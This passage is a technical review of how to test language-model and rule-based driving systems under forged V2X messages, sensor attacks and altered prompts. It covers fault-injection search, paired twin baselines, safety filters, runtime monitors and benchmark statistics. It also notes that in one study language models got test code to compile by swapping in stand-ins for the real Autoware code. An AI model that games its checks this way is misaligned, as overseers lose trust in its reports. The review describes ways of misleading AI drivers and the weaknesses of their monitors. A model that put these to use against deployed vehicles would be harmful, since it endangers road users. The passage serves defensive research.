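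SafeCoop, by contrast, found that losing messages caused more collisions than altering them. The two studies differ in many ways, but one plausible reason for the different result is that SafeCoop's language models had no fixed limit on message age that would have triggered a fallback.

### A twin with true information

The car and its twin have the same application, controller, route, starting position and random seed. They differ only in whether the application receives the stored values from the messages or the true state. The twin has no physical presence in the simulation, so it cannot block the road or make other cars brake.

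| Car using messages | Twin using true information | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Stays safe | Failure caused by communication |
| Fails | Fails | Not attributable to communication |
| Stays safe | Stays safe | No failure |
| Stays safe | Fails | None given |

A failure means entering the junction on red in the traffic-light applications and a collision in the other four. This definition leaves out near misses, so a tester would also need a measure such as time to collision. A driving score would be a poor substitute because it combines danger and lost progress in one number.

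Using an invisible twin avoids running a second simulation but weakens the comparison once the two cars separate. If the message-driven car stops and traffic queues behind it, the twin drives on through traffic that is reacting to the other car. The problem is limited in these tests because the most important vehicles follow scripts. If other drivers reacted freely, two separate simulations would be more reliable.

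The collision threshold also looks too strict. For crossing cars, the paper counts a collision when the vehicles' centres come within 1.8 metres of each other. If one car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide drives straight into the side of another, their centres are still about

4.5 / 2 + 1.8 / 2 ≈ 3.2 m

apart when they touch. Unless the published definition is incomplete, the test could miss ordinary side impacts, both for the car and for its twin.

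### Sixty warnings and one failure

Wu and colleagues ran 112 scenes in CARLA. In 60 of them, the car made at least one decision while its stored information differed from the truth, but only one scene met the rule for a failure caused by communication. A monitor that raised an alarm at every such difference would have raised false alarms in 59 of the 60 scenes.

Only 12 of the 112 scenes contained injected faults, so the single failure does not imply a failure rate of 1 in 112 under attack. The other 100 scenes were ordinary traffic with healthy communication. The researchers used them to check whether their method reported false failures, and it reported none.

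To make the test harder, the researchers expanded the fault suite to 50 scenarios, including some with deliberately weak or badly timed faults. Only seven scenarios initially produced a confirmed failure. Most lost or delayed messages did no harm because the applications detected or tolerated them. False but current information was more likely to change how the car drove.

The researchers then tried to improve the other 43 tests in two ways. A search program changed details such as when the fault started, how strong it was, and the distance and speed of the other cars. Separately, the language model GPT-4o read a report of each failed attempt and rewrote the test description.

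In one test, the traffic-light data froze after the car had already decided to stop, so a stronger fault could not have changed the outcome. GPT-4o identified the timing problem and rewrote the description so that the data stayed frozen while the car was deciding. The car then entered the junction on red, whereas it stopped in the matching run without the fault.

The search produced failures in 23 of the 43 scenarios and the rewriting in 8. Six scenarios appear in both groups, so the total rose from 7 to

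7 + 23 + 8 − 6 = 32

of 50. The successful searches needed a median of 8 simulations and never more than 27. The software then removed or weakened the faults in each confirmed case until any further reduction would have made the failure disappear. Every case came down to a single fault.

### What LAST-V2X leaves untested

An attacker could cause some of the faults these experiments inject, such as a false position or a frozen traffic light, and the search resembles an attacker's practice in a simulator. But the software chooses from a fixed list of faults and sets each one before the run begins. It does not simulate an attacker who watches the car, learns how its defences react and adjusts the next message.

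LAST-V2X uses GPT-4o to write and revise the scenarios, while fixed rules drive the car. It therefore provides a method for testing a language-model driver but no evidence about how one would behave.

The increase from 7 to 32 failures depends heavily on a simplified simulator, because 17 of the 32 came from the search alone, and the search did not run in CARLA. The researchers checked the main failure mechanisms in CARLA, but they say that the search still needs to be validated there. Most results also come from one random seed per scene, and the fault strengths are representative values rather than measurements from real roads.

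### When the tested driver is random

Comparing one run that includes a false message with one that doesn't can show how the message affected a driver that follows fixed rules, but not how it affected a language model, because the model may answer differently each time.

Suppose a model fails in 20 percent of runs at a junction, whether or not anyone forges a message. The chance that the attacked car fails and its unattacked twin does not is

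0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

so the rule would blame a harmless message in 16 percent of pairs. A search makes this worse. If it tries eight versions of the harmless message, the chance of at least one false result is 1 − 0.84⁸, or about 75 percent. Any failure found by searching therefore needs new runs that played no part in the search.

Giving the model the same random seed in both runs is not enough to show that the attack caused a difference between them. Even a harmless change in the message alters the probabilities from which the model draws its words, and one different word can change the rest of the answer.

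*AlpaSafe* (Wang, Guo and Shi, 2026) provides evidence that this matters for a driving model. The researchers had Alpamayo 1.5 propose eight trajectories from the same input at three moments in each of 525 AlpaSim scenes, then simulated all 12,600. The car caused a collision in 289 runs and left the road in 496. When the car followed the first proposal, as Alpamayo does by default, 6.41 percent of runs ended in one of these outcomes. A small trained program then estimated each proposal's risk of a collision and of leaving the road, discarded any proposal if another had lower estimates for both, and picked the highest-scoring of the rest. This reduced the rate to 4.93 percent, which was possible only because some proposals from the same input failed and others did not.

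With a random driver, the tester has to compare failure rates over many runs. The fourth row of the table, in which only the twin fails, then becomes important. Suppose that in 100 pairs only the attacked car fails 14 times and only the unattacked one fails 6 times. Counting the first group alone would suggest 14 failures caused by the attack. The better estimate is

(14 − 6) / 100 = 8 percentage points

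and even that is uncertain. If the attack had no effect, each of the 20 unequal pairs could go either way with equal probability, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 12 percent of the time.

Large effects take fewer runs to detect. In the experiment with three cars in a row, none of the ten runs with the relayed warning ended in a crash, while seven of the ten without it did. By an exact test, chance would produce a difference this large only about 0.3 percent of the time. In a third version, where the middle car had no radio, nine of ten runs ended in a crash. That is too close to seven of ten to show that having no radio is more dangerous than having no relayed warning.

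Averages can also hide opposite effects in different scenarios. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the text that LMDrive receives so that it linked each driving instruction to the relevant hazard. They drove 16 CARLA routes five times each. The average driving score rose by 31.1 percent, but it rose clearly on only five routes, fell on seven and stayed about the same on four. An attack could make one junction much more dangerous while leaving the average almost unchanged. A joint test should therefore report the failure rate for each scenario as well as the total.

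### How many safe runs are enough

A driving system that never fails in testing may still fail on the road. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n safe runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the tests cannot rule out at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 32 runs, the result is 8.9 percent, so a system with that crash rate under attack could still complete all 32 without a crash.

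| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible | Computing time at 111 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% | 1 hour |
| 299 | 1% | 9 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 92 hours |

Wang and colleagues report that one AlpaSim run takes 111 seconds. Several computers could share the runs, so the computing time is manageable for one attack in one scenario. It grows quickly when a benchmark has dozens of scenarios and several attacks, each with its own failure rate.

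The runs must also be independent. Driving ten scenarios thirty times each gives 300 runs but little evidence about an eleventh. The calculation applies to new scenarios only if the tester draws the original ones at random from the kind of traffic the car will meet.

An attacker violates this condition on purpose. Suppose one in a thousand possible messages makes the car enter an occupied junction. If a tester tries 299 randomly chosen messages, there is a 74 percent chance that none is the dangerous one. The tester would then correctly report that the failure rate for random messages is probably below 1 percent. But an attacker who finds the dangerous message can send it every time, so the failure rate under attack may approach 100 percent.

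In the LAST-V2X search, the original tests caused failures in 14 percent of scenarios and the refined tests caused failures in 64 percent, with the same applications. An attacker with more time or a wider choice of messages could cause failures in more than 64 percent. If a search finds no attack, a tester cannot calculate from that result the probability that none exists.

### Proving an action safe before the car takes it

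A proof can cover every case its assumptions allow, including cases nobody thought to test. Engineers cannot yet prove a large language model safe this way, but they can put a smaller program between the model and the car and prove properties of what that program lets through.

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses reachability analysis for this purpose. The language model receives a description of the traffic and ranks three actions, each combining a change of speed with a choice of lane. The software translates the first action into a formula and calculates every state the car could reach while carrying it out. It then removes the states in which the car could touch another road user. If no states remain at some point within the planning period, the action is unsafe and the software tries the next one. If all three fail, or the model does not answer in time, the car follows a fail-safe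 plan that the software has calculated in parallel.

In one example, a car approached a junction at 7.7 metres per second with the instruction to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate and move to the right lane. This failed because the car would have run into the one ahead, so the set of safe states became empty after 2.4 seconds. The second choice also failed, but the third, slowing down in the same lane, passed.

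How the software predicts other cars' movements makes a large difference. Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, the language-model driver that Song and colleagues also tested. They ran both on a simulated four-lane motorway with dense traffic, using ten random seeds and repeating each three times.

| System | Runs without a collision | Average distance in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 94.8 m |
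| SanDRA, assuming other cars do what is most likely | 73.3% | 93.7 m |
| SanDRA, allowing for everything other cars could do | 100% | 88.6 m |
| The same, with formal traffic rules added | 100% | 70.1 m |

The proof supports the third and fourth versions more strongly than the thirty runs without a collision, because it covers every movement that the software considers possible. The runs would be weak evidence on their own, especially as they share ten seeds. The drawback is that the car makes less progress. With the traffic rules added, it spent about 27 percent of the time in a fail-safe action, usually hard braking.

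Checking an action took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to propose the list. Checking all 12 possible combinations without a language model was also faster than waiting for GPT-4o's answer. In this design, the language model supplies a preference among actions, and the car's safety does not depend on it.

The proof depends on the list of other road users. If a forged message removes the crossing car from that list, the software calculates correctly from false information and approves driving into the junction. To prevent this, the software would have to assume that a car might be coming from behind the van until a trusted source rules that out. The ego vehicle would then slow down even when a genuine message reports that the road is clear.

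### Safety when the sensors may be lying

Control barrier functions offer another way to restrict a model's commands. An engineer defines a function h that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At every step, the next state must satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A filter leaves the model's command alone if it meets this condition and otherwise picks the closest command that does.

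Let h be the distance to a stationary car minus a safety margin of 5 metres, and let γ be 0.1. At a distance of 20 metres, h is 15, and after the next step h must be at least 13.5. The car may therefore advance by at most 1.5 metres. At ten steps a second, its maximum speed is 15 metres per second. At a distance of 10 metres, h is 5 and the maximum speed is 5 metres per second. A filter for a real car also has to account for how hard the car can brake.

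*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) explains that the guarantee holds only if the filter applies the condition to the true state, which the car does not know when its sensors are under attack. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) address this by requiring the command to be safe in every state the car could be in. They assume that an attacker controls at most a certain number of sensors. Their software leaves out each possible combination of that many sensors in turn and works out which states fit the recent readings from the rest.

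Suppose two sensors report 20 and 40 metres to the car ahead, and one of them may be compromised. Either distance could be true, so the command has to be safe at 20 metres. If a third sensor also reports 20 metres and at most one is compromised, the software can discard the 40-metre reading. A message about a hidden road usually has no other source to check it against, so if it may be false, the car has to prepare for a crossing vehicle.

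Tan and colleagues tested this filter on drones, not cars. Their proof holds only if the attacker controls no more sensors than assumed, ordinary measurement errors stay within a known range, and at least one command is safe in every possible state. Sometimes no such command existed, and the drone was ordered to hover. That is a reasonable fallback in the air, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger.

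A filter that prevents collisions may still leave a vehicle stuck, which might be enough for an attacker who only wants to block a road. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that repeatedly choosing the closest safe action can keep a robot at the edge of an obstacle instead of leading it around.

### Checks while the model is running

Some runtime checks use the structure of a formally verified system without proving that every movement is safe. In the classic example, the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complex one leaves its permitted range. In a CARLA experiment for *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), an injected fault hid an obstacle in the ego vehicle's lane. The learned driver hit the obstacle in every run, whereas the versions with a separate safety layer braked. Each run ended once the car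 had stopped, so the experiment does not show whether the car could have continued its journey.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a fallback for when its rule-based checking program rejects every proposed trajectory. A vision-language model then suggests a manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing the obstacle, and the same program must approve it before the car carries it out. This nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals in a set of unusual CARLA scenarios, although some runs ended with the car stopped because the system found no acceptable manoeuvre.

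A safety check can also do harm when there is nothing to detect. Li and colleagues added a monitor to LMDrive to intervene when the car was about to turn the wrong way. The monitor never detected such a turn on their routes, but it also limited the car's control commands, which cut short some evasive manoeuvres and lowered the driving score when the monitor was combined with the rewritten text. Testers therefore need to run a safety check without an attack as well as with one.

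*Safety-constrained and runtime-assured LLM multi-agent decision making for intelligent vehicle systems* (Dang and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed recent statistics on runtime checks around a language model. The paper's system chooses actions such as warning a tired driver, recommending a repair or setting the navigation to a safe stopping place, but it does not steer or brake.

Several language-model agents propose the actions. A validator with fixed rules then removes forbidden ones and adds any that the situation requires. If the models time out, return unusable output or fail in certain other ways, a separate fallback chooses actions from facts stored in the vehicle. The researchers wrote 150 scenarios, each in three wordings, and compared the system with a single language model and with a similar group of agents that had neither safeguard. All three used qwen-plus.

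| Result | With both safeguards | Agents without them | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed correctly | 360 of 450 (80.0%) | 169 of 450 (37.6%) | 155 of 450 (34.4%) |
| All safety requirements met | 316 of 360 (87.8%) | 101 of 360 (28.1%) | 91 of 360 (25.3%) |
| Unsafe action chosen when one was possible | 0 of 105 | 11 of 105 | 11 of 105 |

Dang and Gao then removed the safeguards one at a time to find out which was responsible. Removing the validator reduced the share of cases that met all safety requirements from 85.0 to 57.3 percent, and removing the fallback reduced recovery from injected failures from 36.7 percent to zero. This experiment supports a causal claim better than the comparison in the table because only one part of the system changed each time.

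The validator and the answer key follow the same written safety policy, so the improvement shows only that the validator enforces that policy, not that the policy is adequate. Neither the validator nor the answer key would catch a false message that the policy does not cover.

The overall recovery rate also hides large differences between types of input. The system recovered from all 21 inputs with a timeout or a failed connection to the model's provider, and from half of the 24 with an unavailable agent or malformed output. It recovered from none of the others, including those in which the reported facts contradicted one another. The designers had not intended the fallback to handle contradictions, but a cyberattack could easily produce them.

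The difference in unsafe actions, 0 against 11, is less certain than it looks. The 105 inputs are three wordings each of only 35 scenarios. When Dang and Gao compared whole scenarios, the p-value was 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The same value would result if the systems differed in just five scenarios, all in favour of the safeguards:

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

Treating the wordings as 105 independent tests would have made the evidence appear much stronger.

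The researchers also ran 30 scenarios three times each to see how much the decisions varied. All three runs produced the same final set of actions in 27 scenarios (90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 73.5 to 97.9 percent). In one of the other three scenarios, the system met all the safety requirements only in the second run. Fixed checks therefore did not remove all the randomness the language models introduced.

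Finally, Dang and Gao connected the software to real vehicle electronics in an isolated test set-up. All 30 cases produced a clear record of what the system had done, though the confidence interval for that rate extended down to 88.4 percent. In 25 of the 30, the system also chose the correct actions. No case produced a command that the set-up was allowed to pass to the vehicle, so the experiment provides no evidence about what happens after a decision leaves the software.

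## How close existing test environments come

A joint test of the junction example needs a car that reacts, attacks on its sensors and messages, a simulated radio channel, a language model in the driving software and a matching run without the attack. Nine existing test environments each provide some of these. Most concentrate on one kind of attack, but two are broader. *Simutack* (Finkenzeller, Mathur and colleagues, 2023) combines attacks on sensors, internal networks and radio messages in one simulator. *Cybersecurity Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs)* (Ukkusuri, Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks whose effects spread through a city's traffic.

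| Test environment | Closed loop | Sensor attacks | Communication attacks | Realistic radio | Language model under test | Paired baseline | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagnostopoulos and colleagues | Not shown | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | For a detector only | Unclear |
| VaN3Twin framework, Gaber and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Dataset |
| LAST-V2X, Wu and colleagues | Yes | No | Faults only | Simplified | No | Yes | Unclear |
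| SafeCoop | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, single runs | Unclear |
| ReasonBreak with AlpaSim, Teymoorianfard and colleagues | Yes | No | No, only altered prompts | No | Yes | Yes | Benchmark and dataset |
| Bench2ADVLM | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No attack to compare | Unclear |
| Safety2Drive | Without attacks | On detectors only | No | No | Without attacks | For detectors only | Unclear |
| Simutack, Finkenzeller and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
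| Clemson-hosted platform, Ukkusuri and colleagues | Yes | Effects of false GPS only | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

"Unclear" marks software without a confirmed public release.

Simutack covers every column of the table except the one for language models. SafeCoop sends false messages to language-model drivers in a closed loop, but it models radio only as a 200-metre range limit. None of the nine environments tests a language model with a realistic radio model, and none attacks both the language model's sensors and its messages in the same closed-loop run.

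The radio determines which cars receive a false message. When Wu and colleagues reduced the signal loss through buildings in one CARLA town from 5 decibels per metre to 1, the share of road within range rose from 47.7 to 95.8 percent. Making the transmitter ten times stronger or weaker changed that share by less than 4 percentage points.

Two projects from 2026 don't combine traffic scenarios, attack injection and language-model modules either. Gaber and colleagues describe a journal article by Anagnostopoulos's group on a platform that also alters camera images. Its evaluation covers perception models, cooperative positioning and remote driving. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) used language models to write 300,000 driving scenarios and tested fifty language models with multiple-choice questions. The scenarios vary in seven ways, including road layout, driver behaviour and traffic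 density, but none of the seven is an attack. Carmakers may have more complete systems that they have not published.

### One attack layer for the whole car

Simutack connects CARLA, SUMO and OMNeT++ and returns driving commands to CARLA. Many attacks have the same effect on the data, so Simutack doesn't need a separate program for each one. For example, a navigation computer can receive the same wrong position whether an attacker sends false signals to the satellite receiver or alters the data on its way through the car. Finkenzeller and colleagues therefore group attacks by the type of data, such as a single number, a vector or an image, and by whether the attacker changes, adds or deletes it.

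This shortcut suits a test of the computer that receives the data, but it can give misleading results in a test of defences. A monitor on the car's internal network might detect an inserted message by its unusual timing, whereas a spoofed satellite receiver would send its messages on schedule. The two attacks may also affect different parts of the car, since a spoofed receiver gives a false position to every program that uses its data.

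Some attacks need more detailed simulation. For a bright light shining into the camera, the software calculates where the light should appear in each image, so the white patch moves correctly as the car drives.

Finkenzeller and colleagues tested three attacks on a simple autopilot. The autopilot steers using satellite positions and inertial sensors, and it sets its speed from speed-limit signs.

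- When the position updates stopped before a bend, the car drove into a wall.
- When a light blinded the camera, the car missed a speed-limit sign and continued at its higher speed.
- In a platoon of three cars, the leader saw a roadblock and announced a lane change. The second car altered the message before passing it on, so the third stayed in its lane and hit the roadblock.

The cars behaved correctly in the matching runs without attacks, which is good evidence that the attacks caused these failures. But the published autopilot has no input for obstacles, and a car with working obstacle detection might have braked for the roadblock despite the false message. The paper also gives no failure rates. Finkenzeller and colleagues argue that Simutack's sensor data is trustworthy because it comes from CARLA, which many researchers use, but CARLA's popularity is not evidence that the attack layer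 alters the data as a real attack would.

### From one car to a city

The Clemson-hosted platform uses two traffic simulators. METS-R SIM simulates traffic across a whole city, and CARLA simulates a small part of it in detail. Messages pass through Kafka, open-source software for streaming data, where an attacker can falsify them or flood the channel. In one demonstration, CARLA simulated a single road and METS-R SIM simulated the rest of the town, with 1,000 trips in ten minutes.

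Ukkusuri and colleagues studied how an attack on a few vehicles affects others, which a test of a single vehicle would miss. They recorded genuine hard-braking warnings and replayed them when a connected car later used the same road. The car braked sharply, and the nine human-driven cars behind it slowed too. In another test, they sent 1,800 fake ride requests from one place over ten minutes. Empty taxis gathered nearby, leaving fewer for passengers elsewhere.

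An attack on route guidance did much less damage. The team made the navigation software penalize three crossings into Manhattan 10,000 times as heavily, then simulated 200 trips from John F. Kennedy airport. Most vehicles still arrived, and the team found no significant delay. Two hundred cars may be too few to congest the remaining routes. The result also shows that an attack can change a car's route without causing much disruption.

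Evidence for cascading effects is still limited. The project presents most results as graphs of single cases and leaves systematic measurement over repeated runs to future work, so the results show that a disturbance can spread but not how often or how far.

The team had explored a connection to the network simulator ns-3 but not completed it, so they tested flooding on real V2X devices. The receiving roadside unit slowed down above 500 messages a second and lost some messages at 1,000. Fifty legitimate cars each sending ten messages a second would also produce 500. These limits probably reflect the receiver more than a crowded radio channel, because the messages travelled over a local network and a Python program processed them.

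### Real electronics in the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, an electronic control unit from a real car receives simulated signals, and its commands control a simulated vehicle. A vehicle-in-the-loop test uses a whole car. Kordi, Fortier and Miled (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity* that conventional security tests find software weaknesses but miss how an attack and the physical vehicle interact. Tests with moving cars are expensive and risky, so test rigs offer a safer way to study that interaction.

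A simulator may leave out the limits of real hardware. In the flooding test, the roadside unit's processor was sometimes fully occupied and safety alerts came late. A simulated receiver with unlimited capacity would have handled every message on time.

Hardware can also contain connections that a simulator omits because its builders didn't know about them. Kordi and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Tencent's Keen Security Lab found fourteen vulnerabilities in BMW cars. The lab's researchers showed that an attacker who controlled a connected component could send diagnostic requests through the car's central gateway to control units on other internal networks.

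The main benefit of testing a language model on a rig with the car's own computer is a realistic measurement of how long the model takes while that computer also processes camera images. The simulated car keeps moving during this delay, because a rig with real electronics has to run in real time.

Running in real time also limits the number of tests. If each test takes three minutes, one rig can complete 480 a day without stopping, or 360 if it needs a minute to reset after each. Doubling that number requires a second rig with its own control units, whereas a software tester can rent more computers. The results also apply only to the hardware in the rig.

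A tester could run most scenes in software and repeat a few hundred on a hardware rig, including some in which the attack failed. Simutack makes this easier because it can encode its data in the formats that a car's internal networks use. If the rig gives a different result, the tester can look for the simulator assumption that caused the difference.

### Connecting the existing parts

CARLA is the natural base for a joint benchmark, since at least six of the nine test environments already use it. One step of the simulation could work as follows:

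1. The network simulator advances the clock, and SUMO and CARLA move to the same time, as on the platform by Anagnostopoulos and colleagues.
2. CARLA produces the sensor data, and an attack layer like Simutack's alters it.
3. Vehicles and roadside units write messages. The attack software from the VaN3Twin framework changes some of them before the simulated radio carries them.
4. The receiving car stores the messages it accepts and keeps track of their age, as in LAST-V2X.
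5. ROS 2 passes the sensor data and the stored messages to the driving system.
6. The driving system's commands reach CARLA once its response time has passed on the simulated clock.

The third step needs the most adaptation. Gaber and colleagues built their attacks for vehicles that move in SUMO, but the ego vehicle has to move in CARLA. Their attacks use standard European message formats, though, and each run follows a plan that another simulator could read, listing the attackers, attack settings, and start and end times. The attack library would also need new attacks on collective perception messages, because it cannot yet generate a false report that the crossing road is clear.

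Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*, show how difficult such connections can be. They found 248 points in Autoware, an open-source driving system, where its programs receive data from other programs. They then had two language models write small test programs to send hostile inputs to 740 places in the code. Missing or wrongly connected software components, rather than faulty logic, caused 80 percent of the compilation failures on the first attempt.

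During automatic repair, the models often got a test to compile by replacing the Autoware code with a stand-in. All 37 crashes came from stand-ins, so the study confirmed no weakness in Autoware itself. A joint benchmark could have the same problem if an attack reached only a simplified copy of the driving system. Before each series of runs, the tester should send a harmless marked message and check that it arrives at every stage.

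### Where the language model attaches

*Large Language Models in Sensor-Driven Control Systems* (Aghaee and Shaker, 2026) classifies language models partly by how directly they influence a machine's movements. The review of 118 publications found that models that interpret data or give advice are closest to practical use, while direct control is the least mature and riskiest role. A benchmark needs both advisory and controlling models, because an attack on an advisory model has to get past more software before it affects the car.

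The benchmark could compare four driving systems:

- Autoware with fixed rules for V2X messages
- the same Autoware version with a language model that reads the messages and recommends a speed
- a vision-language model whose answers a separate planner turns into a path
- a vision-language-action model that outputs a trajectory

All four should receive the same information. The benchmark should test fixed-template messages separately from free text, because free text gives the attacker more options.

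Testing a version that uses fixed rules instead of a language model shows how much of the danger comes from the model. Suppose a false speed report raises the failure rate from 2 to 30 percent when the language model reads the messages, and from 2 to 26 percent when fixed rules do. The language model then adds only 4 percentage points, but without the comparison a tester might attribute the whole 28-point increase to it. The rules could also do worse than the model, for example by accepting a false report like the one in the experiment by Gaber and colleagues, where a stationary car reported a speed of 166 km/h.

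Autoware likely has weak points of its own. Haque and colleagues counted 2,274 data checks in its code, of which 1,789 compare a value with a range or threshold and only 22 test for late or outdated data. The counts don't measure how well the checks work, but they are a good reason to include old messages with plausible values among the attacks.

Some attacks will not apply to every system. For example, a misleading sentence cannot affect a system of fixed rules that takes only numbers as input. The results should list such cases as not applicable, since counting them as passed tests would inflate the system's score.

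### What to record

The log has to connect the attack to the car's movement. For each decision, it should contain:

- the true positions of all road users
- each message before and after the attack, with an identifier that follows it to the receiver
- the messages the car had stored, and their age
- the complete prompt and images, the model version and its settings
- the answer, the response time and any fallback the car used
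- the resulting steering, throttle and brake commands

Gaber and colleagues already record most of the items that don't concern the language model. They also record post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. It covers the near misses on crossing paths that time to collision leaves out. In a LAST-V2X experiment, two crossing cars passed 2.04 seconds apart when both had radios and 0.28 seconds apart when only one or neither did.

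The final outcome of a test needs more than two categories. AgentDrive distinguishes between reaching the goal safely, stopping safely, driving inefficiently and driving unsafely. If an attack makes a car stop harmlessly, the result counts as a safe stop rather than a crash or a success.

### What 26,000 runs would show

Suppose the benchmark has 50 scenes, 12 attacks, the four driving systems and 10 random seeds. It needs

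50 × 12 × 4 × 10 = 24,000

attacked runs. The runs without attacks add

50 × 4 × 10 = 2,000

because all 12 attacks can share the same baselines. At three minutes of computing per run, the total is

26,000 × 3 / 60 = 1,300 hours

or 65 hours on twenty computers. A single hardware rig would need 54 days without a break.

Three minutes per run is realistic only for short scenes. A language model that makes two decisions a second in a 30-second scene must give 60 answers, which at 1.6 seconds each takes 96 seconds and leaves 84 for everything else. Simulating whole-town traffic takes far longer; runs in the VaN3Twin framework take three to four hours. The three systems with language models would need about 1.2 million answers in total, which could be expensive if the model's provider charges per answer.

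Each combination of an attack and a driving system gets 500 runs, ten for each of 50 scenes. If 10 percent of them fail and the runs are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 13 percent. But runs of the same scene may have similar results. If all ten always had the same result, the 500 runs would provide only as much information as 50, and the interval would widen to about 2 to 18 percent. Using 100 scenes with five seeds each would take the same number of runs and give a better estimate of the failure rate on new scenes, but a worse estimate of how much the model's behaviour varies within each scene.

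Ten attacked runs per scene are too few to measure the failure rate in any single scene precisely. Even if all ten end safely, the true rate could be as high as 26 percent. The benchmark also includes 48 comparisons between attacked and unattacked driving. If none of the attacks had any effect, a test with the usual 5 percent threshold would still flag two or three of these comparisons. The tester therefore needs a stricter threshold, or new runs to confirm each finding.

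### When two attacks work together

An attacker might combine a false message with a disturbed camera image. At the junction, the car might ignore a false "clear" message if its camera shows part of the other car, and it might slow down for a blurred image if it has received no message that the road is clear. Together, the two attacks remove both reasons for caution.

Suppose the car fails in 2 percent of runs without an attack, 10 percent with the false message, 8 percent with the disturbed camera and 35 percent with both. The message alone adds 8 percentage points and the camera attack adds 6. If the effects simply added up, the combined failure rate would be

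2 + 8 + 6 = 16 percent

The actual rate is 35 percent, so the interaction is

35 − 10 − 8 + 2 = 19 percentage points

Another way to predict the combined rate is to assume that the attacks cause failures independently. Some runs would then fail for both reasons, and the expected rate would be 15.5 percent, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

With 500 independent runs in each of the four conditions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the interaction is about 13 to 25 points. If each set of 500 provides only as much information as 50 independent runs, the interval widens to about 1 to 37 points. The attacks would still appear to reinforce each other, but the size of the effect would be very uncertain.

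The calculation is unreliable when failures are already common. If the car fails in 20 percent of normal runs, 70 percent with one attack and 60 percent with the other, adding both increases to the normal rate gives 110 percent, so the interaction would be negative even if every run with both attacks failed. Scenes that the car normally handles well leave more room to measure a combined effect.

Testing every pair of attacks would take too long. Twelve attacks form 66 pairs, and each pair needs 2,000 runs across the four driving systems, which adds 132,000 runs and 6,600 hours. The tester should choose a few pairs in advance, based on how the car works. One good candidate is a false GPS position combined with a patch on the road, since the GPS rules stopped the patch attacks on steering in the study by Wong and colleagues. Another is a false object that appears both in a message and in the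 camera image SafeCoop uses to check messages.

### One joint benchmark or several linked ones

A joint benchmark can measure combined attacks and gives every user the same test scenes, but all its results are limited by one simulator's weaknesses. CARLA's images look artificial, and AlpaSim's reconstructed scenes are hard to change. Neither can simulate how fake bookings redistribute a city's taxis.

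Researchers could instead link specialised benchmarks that share scenario descriptions, log formats and definitions of failure. A radio simulator might calculate how often messages arrive late, and a separate test of the language model could use those delays. This takes fewer resources, but it fails when the car's driving affects what it receives. If the car stops behind a lorry, for example, the lorry may block the next message, and delays calculated in an earlier simulation cannot include that effect.

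Linked benchmarks also need common names for attacks. Gaber and colleagues matched their library to the Automotive Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attack techniques from the industry group Auto-ISAC. Of the library's 76 attack profiles, 71 fall mainly under one technique, which covers false, replayed, suppressed and invented information. The other five are forms of flooding. A large library may therefore contain only a few fundamentally different attacks.

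A small joint benchmark that draws on specialised ones is the better arrangement. Separate tests of messages, cameras and language models need fewer resources and can find promising attacks and suitable scenes. The joint benchmark can then concentrate on cases where timing or a combination of attacks matters. This screening could exclude an attack that works only in combination, so the joint benchmark should include a few attacks that looked harmless on their own.

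### Publishing the attacks

Once the attacks are public, developers can prepare for only those attacks. For example, the filter that cleaned Alpamayo's input text suited the misspellings in the experiment, but Teymoorianfard and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address attackers who adapt or who change the meaning of the text. A system with this filter could score well on the published attacks and still be easy to mislead.

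Keeping some attacks secret would help organisers detect when developers have prepared too narrowly for the published ones. Suppose a driving system fails in 3 percent of runs with published attacks and 20 percent with hidden ones. The hidden attacks may be harder, so the organisers also need to test a system that nobody has adjusted to either set. If that system fails equally often on both, the 17-point gap is good evidence that the first system's developers prepared too narrowly. The organisers would also have to limit how often a developer can submit a system, because repeated scores reveal information about the hidden attacks. They could publish old hidden attacks as they introduce new ones.

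Attack libraries can also help real attackers, but the risk depends on what they contain. A setting that makes a simulated car report too high a speed reveals little that an attacker could not guess, and the attacker would still need a suitable radio, valid credentials and a place where the false report matters. A printable pattern or a text optimised against a model in cars already on the road is more dangerous, because someone could use it almost directly.

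The organisers could publish the simulator, the scenes and the simple falsifications, and share optimised attacks only with vetted laboratories until manufacturers have had time to respond. Outside researchers could not fully check the results during that period. There is a strong case for publishing attacks that exist only as changes to simulated data, because the loss of outside checking would probably outweigh the security benefit of withholding them. Simutack's code is already public, and Ukkusuri and colleagues have released interactive notebooks for running and modifying their simulated attacks.
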